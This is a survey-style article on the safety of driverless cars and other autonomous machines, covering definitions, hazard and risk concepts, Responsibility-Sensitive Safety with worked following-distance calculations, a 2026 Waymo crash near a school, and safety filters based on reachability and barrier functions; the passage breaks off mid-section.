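# Safety of autonomous cognitive systems that act without human oversight

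## What these systems are and why their safety is hard to assure

An autonomous cognitive system is a machine that perceives its surroundings, decides what to do using learned or reasoned models, and acts without a person approving each action. The best-known example is the robotaxi, or driverless taxi. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened its driverless service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). According to the state regulator's data, its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

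Other machines fit the same description. A delivery drone flies a parcel to a garden, chooses where to put it down, and copes with wind, wires and perhaps a dog, all without an operator. A warehouse may run a mixed fleet of driverless carts that divide the jobs among themselves and exchange messages with doors, lifts and shelf sensors. Such a network of devices is part of what engineers call the internet of things. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022), the international vocabulary for the field, counts anything in such a network that senses or acts on the physical world as a device. A single shelf sensor is therefore a device, and although it is hardly autonomous, the network that moves the goods may well be.

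### From sensing to action

Engineers usually describe these machines as a loop. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) divides a driverless car into sensing, understanding, decision and action. When a pedestrian walks towards a kerb, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) deliver raw readings. The understanding stage turns these into a list of objects with positions and speeds, then predicts where each will go next. The pedestrian, for example, may stop or step out. The decision stage plans a path towards the destination that leaves room for those predictions. The brakes, motor and steering carry out the plan, the scene changes, and the loop repeats many times a second. A drone runs the same loop in three dimensions. In the warehouse, each cart runs its own loop, and its actions affect what the other carts sense.

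Developers use machine learning mainly in the two middle stages. Nobody can write down rules that pick out a pedestrian in any coat, light or posture, so developers train a neural network on examples. The system's policy, the rule that maps what it perceives to what it does, is often a trained network too. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes one large model that combines an encoder, which merges camera, lidar and radar readings over time for quick reactions, with a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together) for scenes that need slower interpretation. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) lists both driving actions and predictions about other road users among the model's outputs. The same learned model thus handles both prediction and planning, which older diagrams show as separate stages. Waymo adds a check on correctness and safety that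 runs while the car drives.

Learned perception fails in ways that hand-written software mostly did not. Burton and colleagues give the example of a network that rates an object 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which a human could barely tell from the last, it gives 26% for a person and 67% for a road sign. How much this matters depends on the rest of the car. At 50 km/h a car covers just under 14 metres a second, so at 30 frames a second it travels less than half a metre during one bad frame, and software that averages over several frames will smooth out the error. Over fifteen bad frames in a row it travels about seven metres, which can be the whole margin for stopping. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), the record of a week-long specialist seminar, argues that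 safety is a property of the system, so a "safety metric" for a machine-learning component is a contradiction. Engineers can measure how well the component performs, but they then have to show why that performance makes the vehicle safe.

### Autonomous, automated, cognitive, self-organising

"Autonomous" has no settled meaning. ISO/IEC reserve the word for a system that can change its own goal or its intended domain of use without outside control. A robotaxi does not qualify, because the passenger chooses the destination and the company chooses the city. An expert forum run by acatech, the German academy of engineering, used a less demanding definition, under which the system must reach a predetermined goal independently, adapting to the situation, without human control or detailed programming. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian research institute, points out that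 the ISO/IEC definition contradicts definitions like acatech's. BSI (2024), the British standards body, treats autonomy in its aviation vocabulary as a scale of human oversight and control.

Some specialists would rather drop the word "autonomous". *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) lists it as deprecated. Burton and McDermid (2023) also avoid it in *Closing the gaps*, a study published by the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, and add that a system able to adapt its own goals should not do safety-related work in open environments. The acatech sense is the useful one for questions of safety, because machines can be unsafe well before they can choose their own goals.

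In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, an automated system works without human intervention under specified conditions. Fire alarms and airbags do this, as bidt observes. An autonomous system takes on tasks so varied that its developers cannot specify in advance what it should do in every situation, or always predict what it will do. Rueß (2022) makes much the same distinction in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*. An autopilot that lands an aircraft is automated because its designers planned the task beforehand for a precisely specified context, and because it hands over to a human when it meets something it cannot handle.

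Rueß defines cognition as acquiring knowledge and understanding through experience and the senses. In a machine, it consists of five faculties: perceiving, interpreting (keeping a model of the machine and its surroundings up to date), imagining (running that model forward to plan), acting and learning. None of these requires a mind, and ISO/IEC give a similar caution about words like "knowledge".

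Whether test results still apply to a system in use depends on when it learns. If developers freeze a policy after training and testing it, the deployed version is the one they tested. In continuous learning, training goes on during operation, so the system changes and earlier test results no longer describe it. Rueß judged in 2022 that learning during operation was still impossible for safety-related uses. As a middle course, developers can gather data from the field, retrain centrally and issue a new release. Behaviour then stays fixed only between releases, and Troubitsyna and colleagues note that release cycles are quick enough to make keeping the safety argument current a problem of its own.

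Rueß is mainly interested in a wider class that he calls embodied systems. These are decentralised, dynamic, self-learning and self-organising federations of actors that collaborate on complex tasks in partly unpredictable surroundings. A federation is a group whose members, machines or people, keep their own purposes but exchange information and negotiate a joint plan. Self-organisation is order that arises from local rules and exchanges between members, with no central controller. For example, if each warehouse cart takes the nearest open job and gives way to heavier traffic, the carts may eventually settle into lanes that nobody drew. Those lanes are emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that no designer specified in any one member. If the same rules produce gridlock, that is emergent behaviour too. Swarms of drones face the same problem.

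Rueß described a generation of machines he expected to arrive, and existing machines match his description only in part. In one of his scenarios, factories and shippers bid for work on a product that the customer designed. He thought a prototype was feasible with 2022 technology, but conceded that nobody had a foundational understanding of how to compose such services.

### Hazard, harm and risk

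Harm is injury or damage. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. A robotaxi moving at 40 km/h with a pedestrian missing from its list of objects is in a hazardous state, but no harm follows if the pedestrian stays on the kerb. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Müller, Jung and colleagues, in *Safeguarding autonomous systems*, give the usual engineering definition, which multiplies the two. Suppose a scraped bumper happens once in 1,000 hours and has a severity of 1 unit, while a serious injury happens once in a million hours and has a severity of 1,000 units. Both then carry a risk of 0.001 units per hour. The two risks are equal only because the injury was given a severity of 1,000, and choosing that number is a moral judgement about how much worse an injury is than a scraped bumper.

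Burton and McDermid mention a target of one hazardous event in ten million hours, which appears in EU regulation and elsewhere. Assuming a Waymo ride lasts twenty minutes, the California rides add up to 17,000 hours a day, so the target allows one event in about 590 days. A test fleet of ten cars driving round the clock would need 114 years to cover ten million hours, so a developer can't prove by test driving alone that a system meets the target before launching it.

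A developer can limit the system to an operational design domain, the set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) it was designed for. For a robotaxi, this might be the mapped streets of one city. If the car reaches the edge of that domain, or something on board breaks, it has to enter a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. ISO and SAE give the example of a car that switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help. A drone must find somewhere to land. A narrow domain removes many hazards but, as Burton and colleagues say, it also means the machine does less.

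### Three sources of danger

When a robotaxi runs into the back of a stopped van, the cause may be a failed component, such as the radar or the brakes. Protection against component failure is called functional safety, and its standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262. The method is well established. Engineers model the system, trace what each fault would lead to, and add backups or shutdowns where the consequences are bad.

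In another scenario, every part of the car worked. It tracked the van's position and speed correctly throughout but followed too closely to stop. Avoiding this kind of bad decision, made when nothing has malfunctioned, is a matter of nominal safety.

An automated vehicle can respond dangerously to a stopped van even when its hardware is sound and its planning rule sensible. Low sun may have washed out the camera image, the training data may have held too few vans parked at an angle, or the people who wrote the requirements may never have considered a van stopped just past a bend. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases. It defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, either in the specification or in the performance of the parts. It excludes cyberattacks, as well as component faults, which ISO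 26262 covers. Circumstances that expose an insufficiency, such as low sun, are called triggering conditions.

These categories overlap, since tailgating could equally be classed as an insufficient specification under ISO 21448. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A spare radar does not fix a rule that lets a car follow too closely, and even the best rule for following distance cannot help if the car never detects the van.

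### Three assumptions that no longer hold

Established safety engineering assumes fixed behaviour, a known environment and a human as the last resort. Rueß sets the conventional computer-controlled machine, the embedded system, against the embodied kind:

| | Embedded systems | Embodied systems |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Centralised | Federated |
| Behaviour | Deterministic | Largely unpredictable |
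| Context | Well defined | Uncertain |
| Maintenance | Updates | Self-learning |
| Human control | Yes | Increasingly no |

He concludes that regulators cannot certify systems in the right-hand column at all, because current regimes require the behaviour and its context to be fully specified and verified before the system enters service. That is too strong for the machines now in use. Confining a robotaxi to mapped streets partly restores the known environment, and freezing a software release restores fixed behaviour for a while, but the robotaxi has no driver at all.

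Losing the driver costs more than it may seem. A driver who notices a faulty assistance system can switch it off and carry on. With nobody at the wheel that option is gone, so, as Burton and colleagues point out, the components themselves have to be more reliable. People can still be involved in several ways:

- Approving: a person confirms each action before it happens, so the machine only advises.
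- Supervising: a person watches the machine work and steps in when needed.
- Answering questions: in remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises while the system keeps control of its motion.
- Absent: nobody can intervene or give guidance, which is how BSI's *Human out of the loop* (2024) defines that phrase.

### The semantic gap

Burton and McDermid attribute the difficulty to complexity. They call a system complex if its parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody would predict even from knowing the parts and their interactions. Complexity creates what they call the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. For example, the intention that a self-driving car should let ambulances through is clear, but specifying it requires deciding whether the car may cross a red light or mount the kerb to make room, and what it should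 do when the siren is audible but the ambulance is out of sight. Reacting to emergency vehicles is one of the areas where Burton and McDermid found that the standards needed more specific guidance.

The gap has three causes: the surroundings are too varied and changeable to describe in full, the system itself is hard to predict, and it takes over decisions that used to rest on human judgement. Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning shifts the difficulty rather than removing it. Developers can supply examples of good driving instead of writing rules, but they must then show that the learned behaviour matches what they intended, and the inner workings of a trained network are hard to decipher.

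This problem is not new. Burton and colleagues grant that any complex system has it to some degree, and human drivers are licensed without anyone specifying their behaviour in full. But an examiner can assume that a learner knows what an ambulance is for, and Burton and McDermid argued in 2023 that machines lack this grasp of context. Vision-language models have since weakened that argument, though how far is disputed. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, warns that even the largest models still hallucinate, and that a car, unlike a chatbot, offers no second try. Thirumalai has an interest in making this warning, since he was criticising competitors who rely on a single end-to-end model. But the seminar led by Troubitsyna had similarly concluded two years earlier that better learning algorithms alone will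 not settle the safety question. Waymo (2026) also argues that a driving model needs safety governance around it.

Burton and McDermid classify uncertainty by where it arises. Specification uncertainty is doubt about what safe behaviour would be. Technical uncertainty is doubt about how the parts will perform, such as whether the system will mistake a pedestrian for a road sign. Assurance uncertainty is doubt about whether the safety argument and its evidence are sound. They also classify uncertainty by how well it can be described. Engineers can put a probability on how often a sensor misreads in rain. For some situations, they can describe a plausible scenario but have no figures. Some gaps in a model can be revealed only by something outside the system.

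ISO 21448 addresses these blind spots by calling for an argument that unknown triggering conditions are rare enough, but according to Burton and McDermid it gives no guidance on how to set that threshold. They expect some unknown conditions to remain in any complex system, however much it is tested. They therefore demand that a system be resilient to events nobody foresaw, as well as robust to those that someone did. How much resilience a system needs depends on its task. A function that reads traffic signs and warns of the speed limit leaves far less uncertainty than one that must recognise pedestrians in a city.

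## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal duty of care

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for how a driverless car should behave towards other road users. It covers nominal safety, which is whether the car's decisions are safe when its components work correctly. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set it out for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They doubted that test mileage could ever show that a car's decisions were safe enough, and wanted rules exact enough for an engineer to prove that a car obeys them.

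No car can follow the obvious rule that it must never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a motorway may have other cars ahead, behind and on both sides, and if they all close in, it cannot avoid a collision. It could avoid that position only by staying off wide roads, which for Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues amounts to staying in the parking lot. They therefore require only that the car never cause a crash and that it be careful enough to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes.

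RSS bases its definition of "cause" on the duty of care in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Anyone whose actions could harm others must take reasonable care, and courts decide case by case what is reasonable. A machine needs that standard defined in advance, so RSS specifies what a driver may assume about other road users and requires the car to be ready for the worst that those assumptions allow.

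The assumptions have to match how people judge responsibility and still let the car get through traffic. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else would need to adjust their speed would be very careful, but it would hardly ever change lanes in a busy city.

### Five rules and what they require

RSS starts from five rules that any driving instructor would recognise:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
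2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

Under the right-of-way rule, for example, a car may not drive into someone stuck in the middle of the junction, even if it has a green light.

Three definitions express these rules mathematically. A *safe distance* is a gap large enough for the car behind to stop in time, even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it reasonably might. A sideways version applies to cars in neighbouring lanes. A *dangerous situation* exists when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars travelling abreast are always too close lengthwise, but this isn't dangerous while both keep to their lanes.

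The *proper response* is what a car must do once a situation becomes dangerous, which depends on how the danger arose. A car that has got too close to the one ahead must brake, and a car that has drifted towards the one beside it must stop drifting. If the other driver fails to respond, the fifth rule requires the car to brake or swerve to avoid a crash, as long as it breaks none of its duties to anyone else. Whoever fails to make the proper response is responsible for the crash that follows.

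### Deriving the following distance

The formula for one car following another comes from a worst case. The car ahead is moving at speed v_f and suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the car behind has to allow for. It stops after v_f²/(2b_max) metres.

The car behind is moving at v_r and needs a response time ρ before its brakes act. At worst it is accelerating at a rate a throughout that time, so it covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² metres and reaches a speed of v_r + ρa. Then it brakes at b_min, the least braking it commits itself to, and travels another (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) metres before it stops. The gap has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

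d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². During the response time, the car behind covers 10.4 m and speeds up to 21.5 m/s. It then needs another 57.8 m to stop, while the car ahead stops in 25 m. The safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m, slightly more than the two-second gap learner drivers are taught to keep.

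If the car behind can brake at only 2 m/s², half the earlier rate, its braking distance doubles to 115.6 m. The safe distance more than doubles, to about 101 m, because the car ahead's stopping distance is unchanged.

### The proof and its premises

The proof that a car following this rule never hits the car in front rests on six premises:

- The car ahead never brakes harder than b_max and never rolls backwards.
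- The car behind starts braking within the response time ρ and until then accelerates at no more than a.
- It then brakes at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.
- It never sets off from a standstill while the situation is dangerous.
- It knows the gap and both speeds correctly.
- The braking it commits itself to is gentler than the hardest braking of the car ahead (b_min is less than b_max).

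The argument uses induction to show that one stretch of driving is free of collisions and that each such stretch leads to another. The car behind may set off only when the situation is safe, so the situation is safe at the start. After that, it either stays safe forever or becomes dangerous at some first moment. If it stays safe, there is no collision, because the cars must come dangerously close before they touch.

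If the situation becomes dangerous, the gap at that moment is exactly the safe distance, and the car makes the proper response. The formula for that distance already allows for the worst that can happen next, so the car either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the one ahead. If it stops, it waits until the situation is safe before moving off. In both cases the car is safe again, and the same reasoning applies from there. In control theory, the states with a safe gap belong to a safe set, because braking from them always avoids a collision with the car ahead.

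A car in traffic can work out its duty to each other car separately and obey the strictest one, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose duties that never conflict. If they had also required a car to speed up when someone tailgates it, that duty could conflict with braking for the car in front.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" extends the argument to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users, and concludes that no collision could occur if everyone followed the rules. The paper calls this result "utopia", but human drivers do not meet the condition that everyone complies.

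The more modest claim, that a compliant car never causes a crash, is true by definition, because RSS defines responsibility as failing to make the proper response. The mathematics can't settle whether a court would assign blame in the same way. The paper raises a case that shows how far RSS's definition and a court's judgment can differ. A car follows another at a safe distance. The leader swerves at the last moment round a stationary car, and the follower, which could not see the stationary car, runs into it. The follower was entitled to assume that the leader was also keeping a safe distance. The leader broke the rules but hit nothing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility for such a crash is unclear.

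### Where the premises give way

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) compared these premises with actual roads. Its criticism is damaging, even though it came from people who wanted RSS to succeed. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work and employed Weast.

Braking depends on the grip between each tyre and the patch of road under it. Koopman and colleagues describe a leader braking on a cleared wheel track in snow while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. In the example above, a follower that kept its 43 m gap but could brake at only 2 m/s² would hit the stationary leader at about 15 m/s, or 55 km/h. Turning also uses grip that the car needs for braking. On a downhill slope, gravity pulls against the brakes, and the brakes can fade with heat or get wet. The leader may also stop faster than b_max allows, perhaps because its owner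 has fitted better tyres or it has hit a boulder.

They also found that the formula can fail when the follower has much better brakes than the leader. The two cars can then collide while both are still moving, even though the follower would have come to rest further back. If the leader brakes at 4 m/s² and the follower at 8 m/s², with the rest of the example unchanged, the formula gives a required distance of zero, yet the follower gains about 2.4 m before it slows to the leader's speed. Koopman and colleagues added a term for this case. The original proof had ruled it out by assuming that b_min is less than b_max, but it is not unusual for a driverless car with good brakes to follow an old lorry.

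RSS also depends on accurate perception. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) points out that the original distance formula assumes every car knows the exact speed of every other car at all times. Overestimating the lead car's speed by 1 m/s shortens the calculated gap in the example by 2.6 m, which a sensible margin can absorb. Missing or misidentifying an object is much worse. If a neural network mistakes a pedestrian for a road sign, the car calculates its distance from the wrong thing, and the proof no longer applies to the pedestrian. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with perception separately, by having at least two independent sensing systems able to detect every object. This makes misses rarer, but working out how much rarer requires the kind of statistical argument that RSS was meant to avoid.

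### Choosing the numbers

Someone also has to choose the parameters, and the table shows how the 43 m gap changes with them. The quicker response in the fourth row comes from a set of values that *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) quotes from a calibration study.

| Change to the worked example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The car ahead could stop dead (no limit on b_max) | 68 m |
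| A 10% downhill slope costs each car about 1 m/s² of braking | 59 m |
| Quicker response (ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s²) | 34 m |

A higher b_max makes the premise about the car ahead true more often, but it also makes the car keep a longer following distance, and other drivers will fill the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, since they define what every driver may assume about the others. Regulators seem to me the right people to decide, but that leaves open which values they should choose.

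No single set of values suits all conditions, because the following distance needed on ice would be unacceptably long in good weather. Koopman and colleagues calculate that cars travelling at 25 m/s need a distance of about 40 m if both have good brakes and the road is good, but 727 m if the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip.

Their answer is to divide the operational design domain into many small pieces, which they call micro-ODDs. One might be flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph, another a steep hill with patches of ice. Engineers prove the car safe within the limits of each piece, and the car switches between pieces as conditions change. They admit that this seems only to move the uncertainty elsewhere, because the proof holds only if the car has correctly recognised which piece it is in, and that again depends on perception. But engineers know where the remaining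 uncertainty is and can test for it, for example by having the car try its brakes from time to time.

### Repairing the logic

Hasuo addressed a different weakness, the looseness of the original argument. In this version, each rule pairs a condition, which the car can check from current positions and speeds, with a proper response to carry out when the condition is about to fail. The response must not lead to a collision if it starts while the condition holds, and it must respect the five principles. The safety proof assumes that other road users respect these principles. Because the car's response must also respect them, other road users can assume the same of the car.

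The restatement makes explicit that the contract excludes cases such as a comet instantly stopping the car ahead, or a lead car with worse brakes than the car following it. Hasuo also concedes that the responsibility requirement is not strictly a theorem, because the five principles are stated only informally.

Covering every driving scenario remained an open problem in 2022, because each one needs its own rule and proof, and there are a great many. Hasuo replies that a proved rule stays proved, so the set of rules can only grow, and that a simple checker can enforce the existing rules on a complicated planner. Situations with no rule are left to the planner's best effort.

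The other problem was that people had written the proofs by hand. While restating the basic rules precisely enough for a theorem prover, Roohi and colleagues had found several inconsistencies in the original. They could not express the problem in any of the nine automatic verification tools they examined. Four years later, Hasuo still saw no suitable automatic tool and recommended provers that a person can guide.

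### Comparison with a careful driver

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, states the duty of care differently, by comparing the system with a careful and competent human driver. If such a driver would have avoided a crash, the crash counts against the system. Engineers have built several computer models of this driver, including a Japanese one and the fuzzy safety model, which the regulation prescribes (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*).

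"Fuzzy" here means that danger is a matter of degree. RSS instead has a threshold. In the worked example, the car is unrestricted at 44 m, but at 42 m it must brake at 4 m/s² or more. The fuzzy model calculates a comfortable distance and a critical distance, and scales its braking between them.

Xiao and colleagues give the regulation's values as a reaction time of 0.75 s, comfortable braking of 4 m/s², and maximum braking of 6 m/s², or 7 m/s² for the other car. With these values and both cars travelling at 20 m/s, the model driver does nothing if the distance is more than about 40 m. It brakes at about 2 m/s² at 31 m, and at the full comfortable rate of 4 m/s² at 22 m or less. A second measure tracks whether a collision is imminent at current speeds, and can raise the braking to as much as 6 m/s². This is closer to how people drive. No theorem guarantees that the model driver will never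 hit anything, but none is needed because the model is meant as a standard for comparison.

Xiao and colleagues used the models to sort simulated crashes. Their system, CARS, trains a simulated opponent to provoke collisions with the automated car under test, in scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. A crash that nobody could have avoided is not evidence of a fault in the tested car. So for each of 408 crashes, they replayed the opponent's movements exactly and put a reference driver in the tested car, on the same path but with control of the brakes. If the reference driver avoided the crash, they attributed the original crash to the tested car.

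The tested car was to blame for 79.7% of the crashes under the Japanese model, 88.7% under the fuzzy model and 97.1% under RSS. The better the reference driver is at avoiding crashes, the more often the car is to blame. The car was to blame under all three models in 73.8% of the crashes and under none of them in 2.2%. In the remaining 24%, nearly 100 crashes, the result depends on which model of a careful driver is used.

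None of these figures is a failure rate for real cars, since the researchers built CARS to find attributable crashes and tested it on research planners. The attribution is also limited because the reference drivers can brake but not steer. The share of crashes attributed under the fuzzy model fell to 57.5% at a German roundabout, where braking alone prevents fewer crashes. In addition, the opponent never reacts to the substitute driver. Every road user in the study is a vehicle, so the method does not yet cover pedestrians.

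### When the software runs somewhere else

The response time ρ has become more important as developers try moving some of a car's computing to outside servers, which saves power and hardware but makes the car's response depend on a wireless link. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, used RSS to decide when a car can safely do this. In their simulation, the car's response time to an object that suddenly appeared was 0.319 s with all computing on board and 0.450 s with a nearby server planning its path.

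In the worked example, these times give safe distances of about 36 m and 41 m. A simple system would switch back to on-board planning as soon as the gap fell below 41 m. Dehler and colleagues add an intermediate state, which they call *guarded*, that begins at 41 m. In this state the car keeps using the server while it gets the on-board planner ready. Switching back takes 0.054 s if the planner is already warming up, so the car can wait until the gap falls to about 38 m, the safe distance for the on-board response time plus the switch.

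A second car deliberately provoked dangerous situations during eight drives on public roads in Ulm. The guarded state prevented an unnecessary switch seven times and gave the test car time to prepare for a necessary one six times. Four times, the situation went straight from safe to dangerous.

The response times are 99th percentiles, so the car exceeds them in about one cycle in a hundred, or once every ten seconds at ten cycles a second. Dehler and colleagues accept this because the next cycle comes a tenth of a second later and will probably be on time. That may well be good enough in practice, but the induction proof requires ρ to be an upper limit, and with a percentile the guarantee is statistical. Their finding that the method is safer than two alternatives also calls for some caution, because they measured safety by time spent in situations that RSS classes as dangerous, which their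 method is designed to avoid.

### A child between stopped cars

The rule about limited visibility is the hardest to apply, as a crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary report on the crash from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents. At about 8:30 in the morning, a Waymo dropped off its passenger outside an elementary school, turned left and drove north, empty, at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the oncoming lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between its front and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo braked but struck her near its front right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

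Waymo said the child came suddenly from behind a double-parked SUV and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026). The NTSB instead describes a queue of cars. The difference matters because children getting out of queued cars outside a school at drop-off time is among the most foreseeable events on the road.

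RSS requires a car to make the proper response to anyone it can see, and by both accounts the Waymo braked once the girl came out. It is less clear whether the car should have been going more slowly beforehand. Under RSS, a car must assume that any concealed spot may hold someone moving at any reasonable speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss nearly this case, a child behind a parked car, and allow the car to assume that the child will not run out. On that reading, 17 mph was fine and the Waymo bears no responsibility. But they also give pedestrians priority on a typical residential street and expect cars there to be cautious, and they let the maximum speed a car must assume for hidden people vary with the place and circumstances.

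If a regulator required cars near schools to allow for a hidden child running at 3 m/s, a car passing 1.5 m from the queue would have half a second before the child was in its path, which is the entire response time in the worked example. To be sure of missing the child, the car would have to almost stop at every gap. The choice of assumed speed can therefore excuse the car completely or bring traffic to a halt. Koopman and colleagues write that treating every parked car as certain to hide a child would mean "gridlock 24 hours a day".

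They propose a compromise in which the car would estimate how likely a child is to run out and choose its speed to match. The estimate would be low in the middle of the night, higher with children about, and very high once a ball has rolled into the road. They also suggest that a cautious early vehicle might stay below 20 km/h in many conditions, because at that speed it can stop quickly and seldom kills a pedestrian it hits. The Waymo was going faster than that outside a school at the busiest time of the morning. I think the compromise better describes what a careful driver does, though it brings probabilities back into a method designed to do without them.

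The legal limit is also disputed. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash, because school zones have a 15 mph limit. The NTSB places the collision in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of the 15 mph one. Both could be right, because a car at 17 mph covers 40 feet in less than two seconds, and the preliminary report does not give the Waymo's speed in the slower zone it had just left.

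The extra two miles an hour matter because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes as much road as stopping from just under 16 mph. By Waymo's figures, a car that began braking at the same spot and equally hard, but from 15 mph, would have stopped just short of her.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation five days after the crash, the second in a short time into how Waymo's cars behave near children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026). The opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), covers both speed limits and whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when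 it published its account in March 2026.

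## Safe states and the filters that keep a learned controller inside them

A rule such as the RSS following distance protects people only if the car obeys it, and a trained network may not. During training, developers can reward the network for keeping its distance, but it may still propose a dangerous action in an unfamiliar scene. Many engineers therefore leave the network as it is and add a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces any that would take the system out of its safe set. A safe set is a set of states from which some available action always keeps the system out of danger. The filter works even if nobody understands the network, but it requires someone to work out the safe set.

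### Not crashing, and still able not to crash

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wide wall 20 m away, and its brakes can slow it by 4 m/s². It needs 50 m to stop, so it will hit the wall at 56 km/h even if it brakes as hard as it can. Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* calls this an "inevitable collision state". A filter that checked only for contact would let the car enter this state, because the car hasn't touched anything yet.

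*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) gives the usual definitions. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it, and control invariant if at least one controller could keep the system there. The collision-free states are usually not control invariant, since they include the car 20 m from the wall. The largest control invariant set within them is the maximal safe set. For the braking car, it contains every state in which the stopping distance, v²/(2b), is no more than the distance to the wall.

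A state in the maximal safe set can still be dangerous under a particular network, because the network may not take the action that would keep the car safe. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, therefore distinguish between a policy's own feasible set, from which it drives safely forever, and its recoverable set. Their filter acts only in the recoverable set, where the policy would eventually crash but a correction can still bring the car back to the feasible set.

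### Working backwards from failure

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the maximal safe set by working backward from failures. We can divide the car's possible states into small cells, each covering a narrow range of distance and speed. We first mark every cell in which the car has hit the wall. Then we mark every cell from which every available action leads to a marked cell one moment later, and repeat this step until it adds no more cells. The unmarked cells are the safe set.

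The full method does this in continuous time, by solving a partial differential equation for a value function:

V(x) = the largest, over all ways of controlling the system, of the smallest future margin to failure

If V is zero or more, some way of controlling the system avoids failure. The slope of V also shows which action best avoids it. If wind or another driver may interfere, the calculation assumes the disturbance is always the worst possible within a stated limit, as in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026).

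To use the method, engineers must know which states count as failure, how the system moves, and the limits on both its controls and the disturbances. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 divisions for each variable, the braking car needs 10,000 cells. A quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) has 13 variables for its position, orientation, velocity and rate of turning, so it needs 10²⁶ cells. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five variables. Beyond that, DeepReach makes the calculation feasible by training a neural network to approximate V, but the resulting safe set is an estimate.

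### Barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces that calculation with a formula. An engineer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the filter stops h from falling too fast. For a car at distance d from an obstacle, with speed v and braking b, a good choice is the distance left over after stopping:

h = d − v²/(2b)

The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at the acceleration a, so dh/dt = −v − va/b. The filter requires dh/dt + αh ≥ 0, where α sets how quickly the car may use up its margin. Rearranging gives a limit on the acceleration:

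a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

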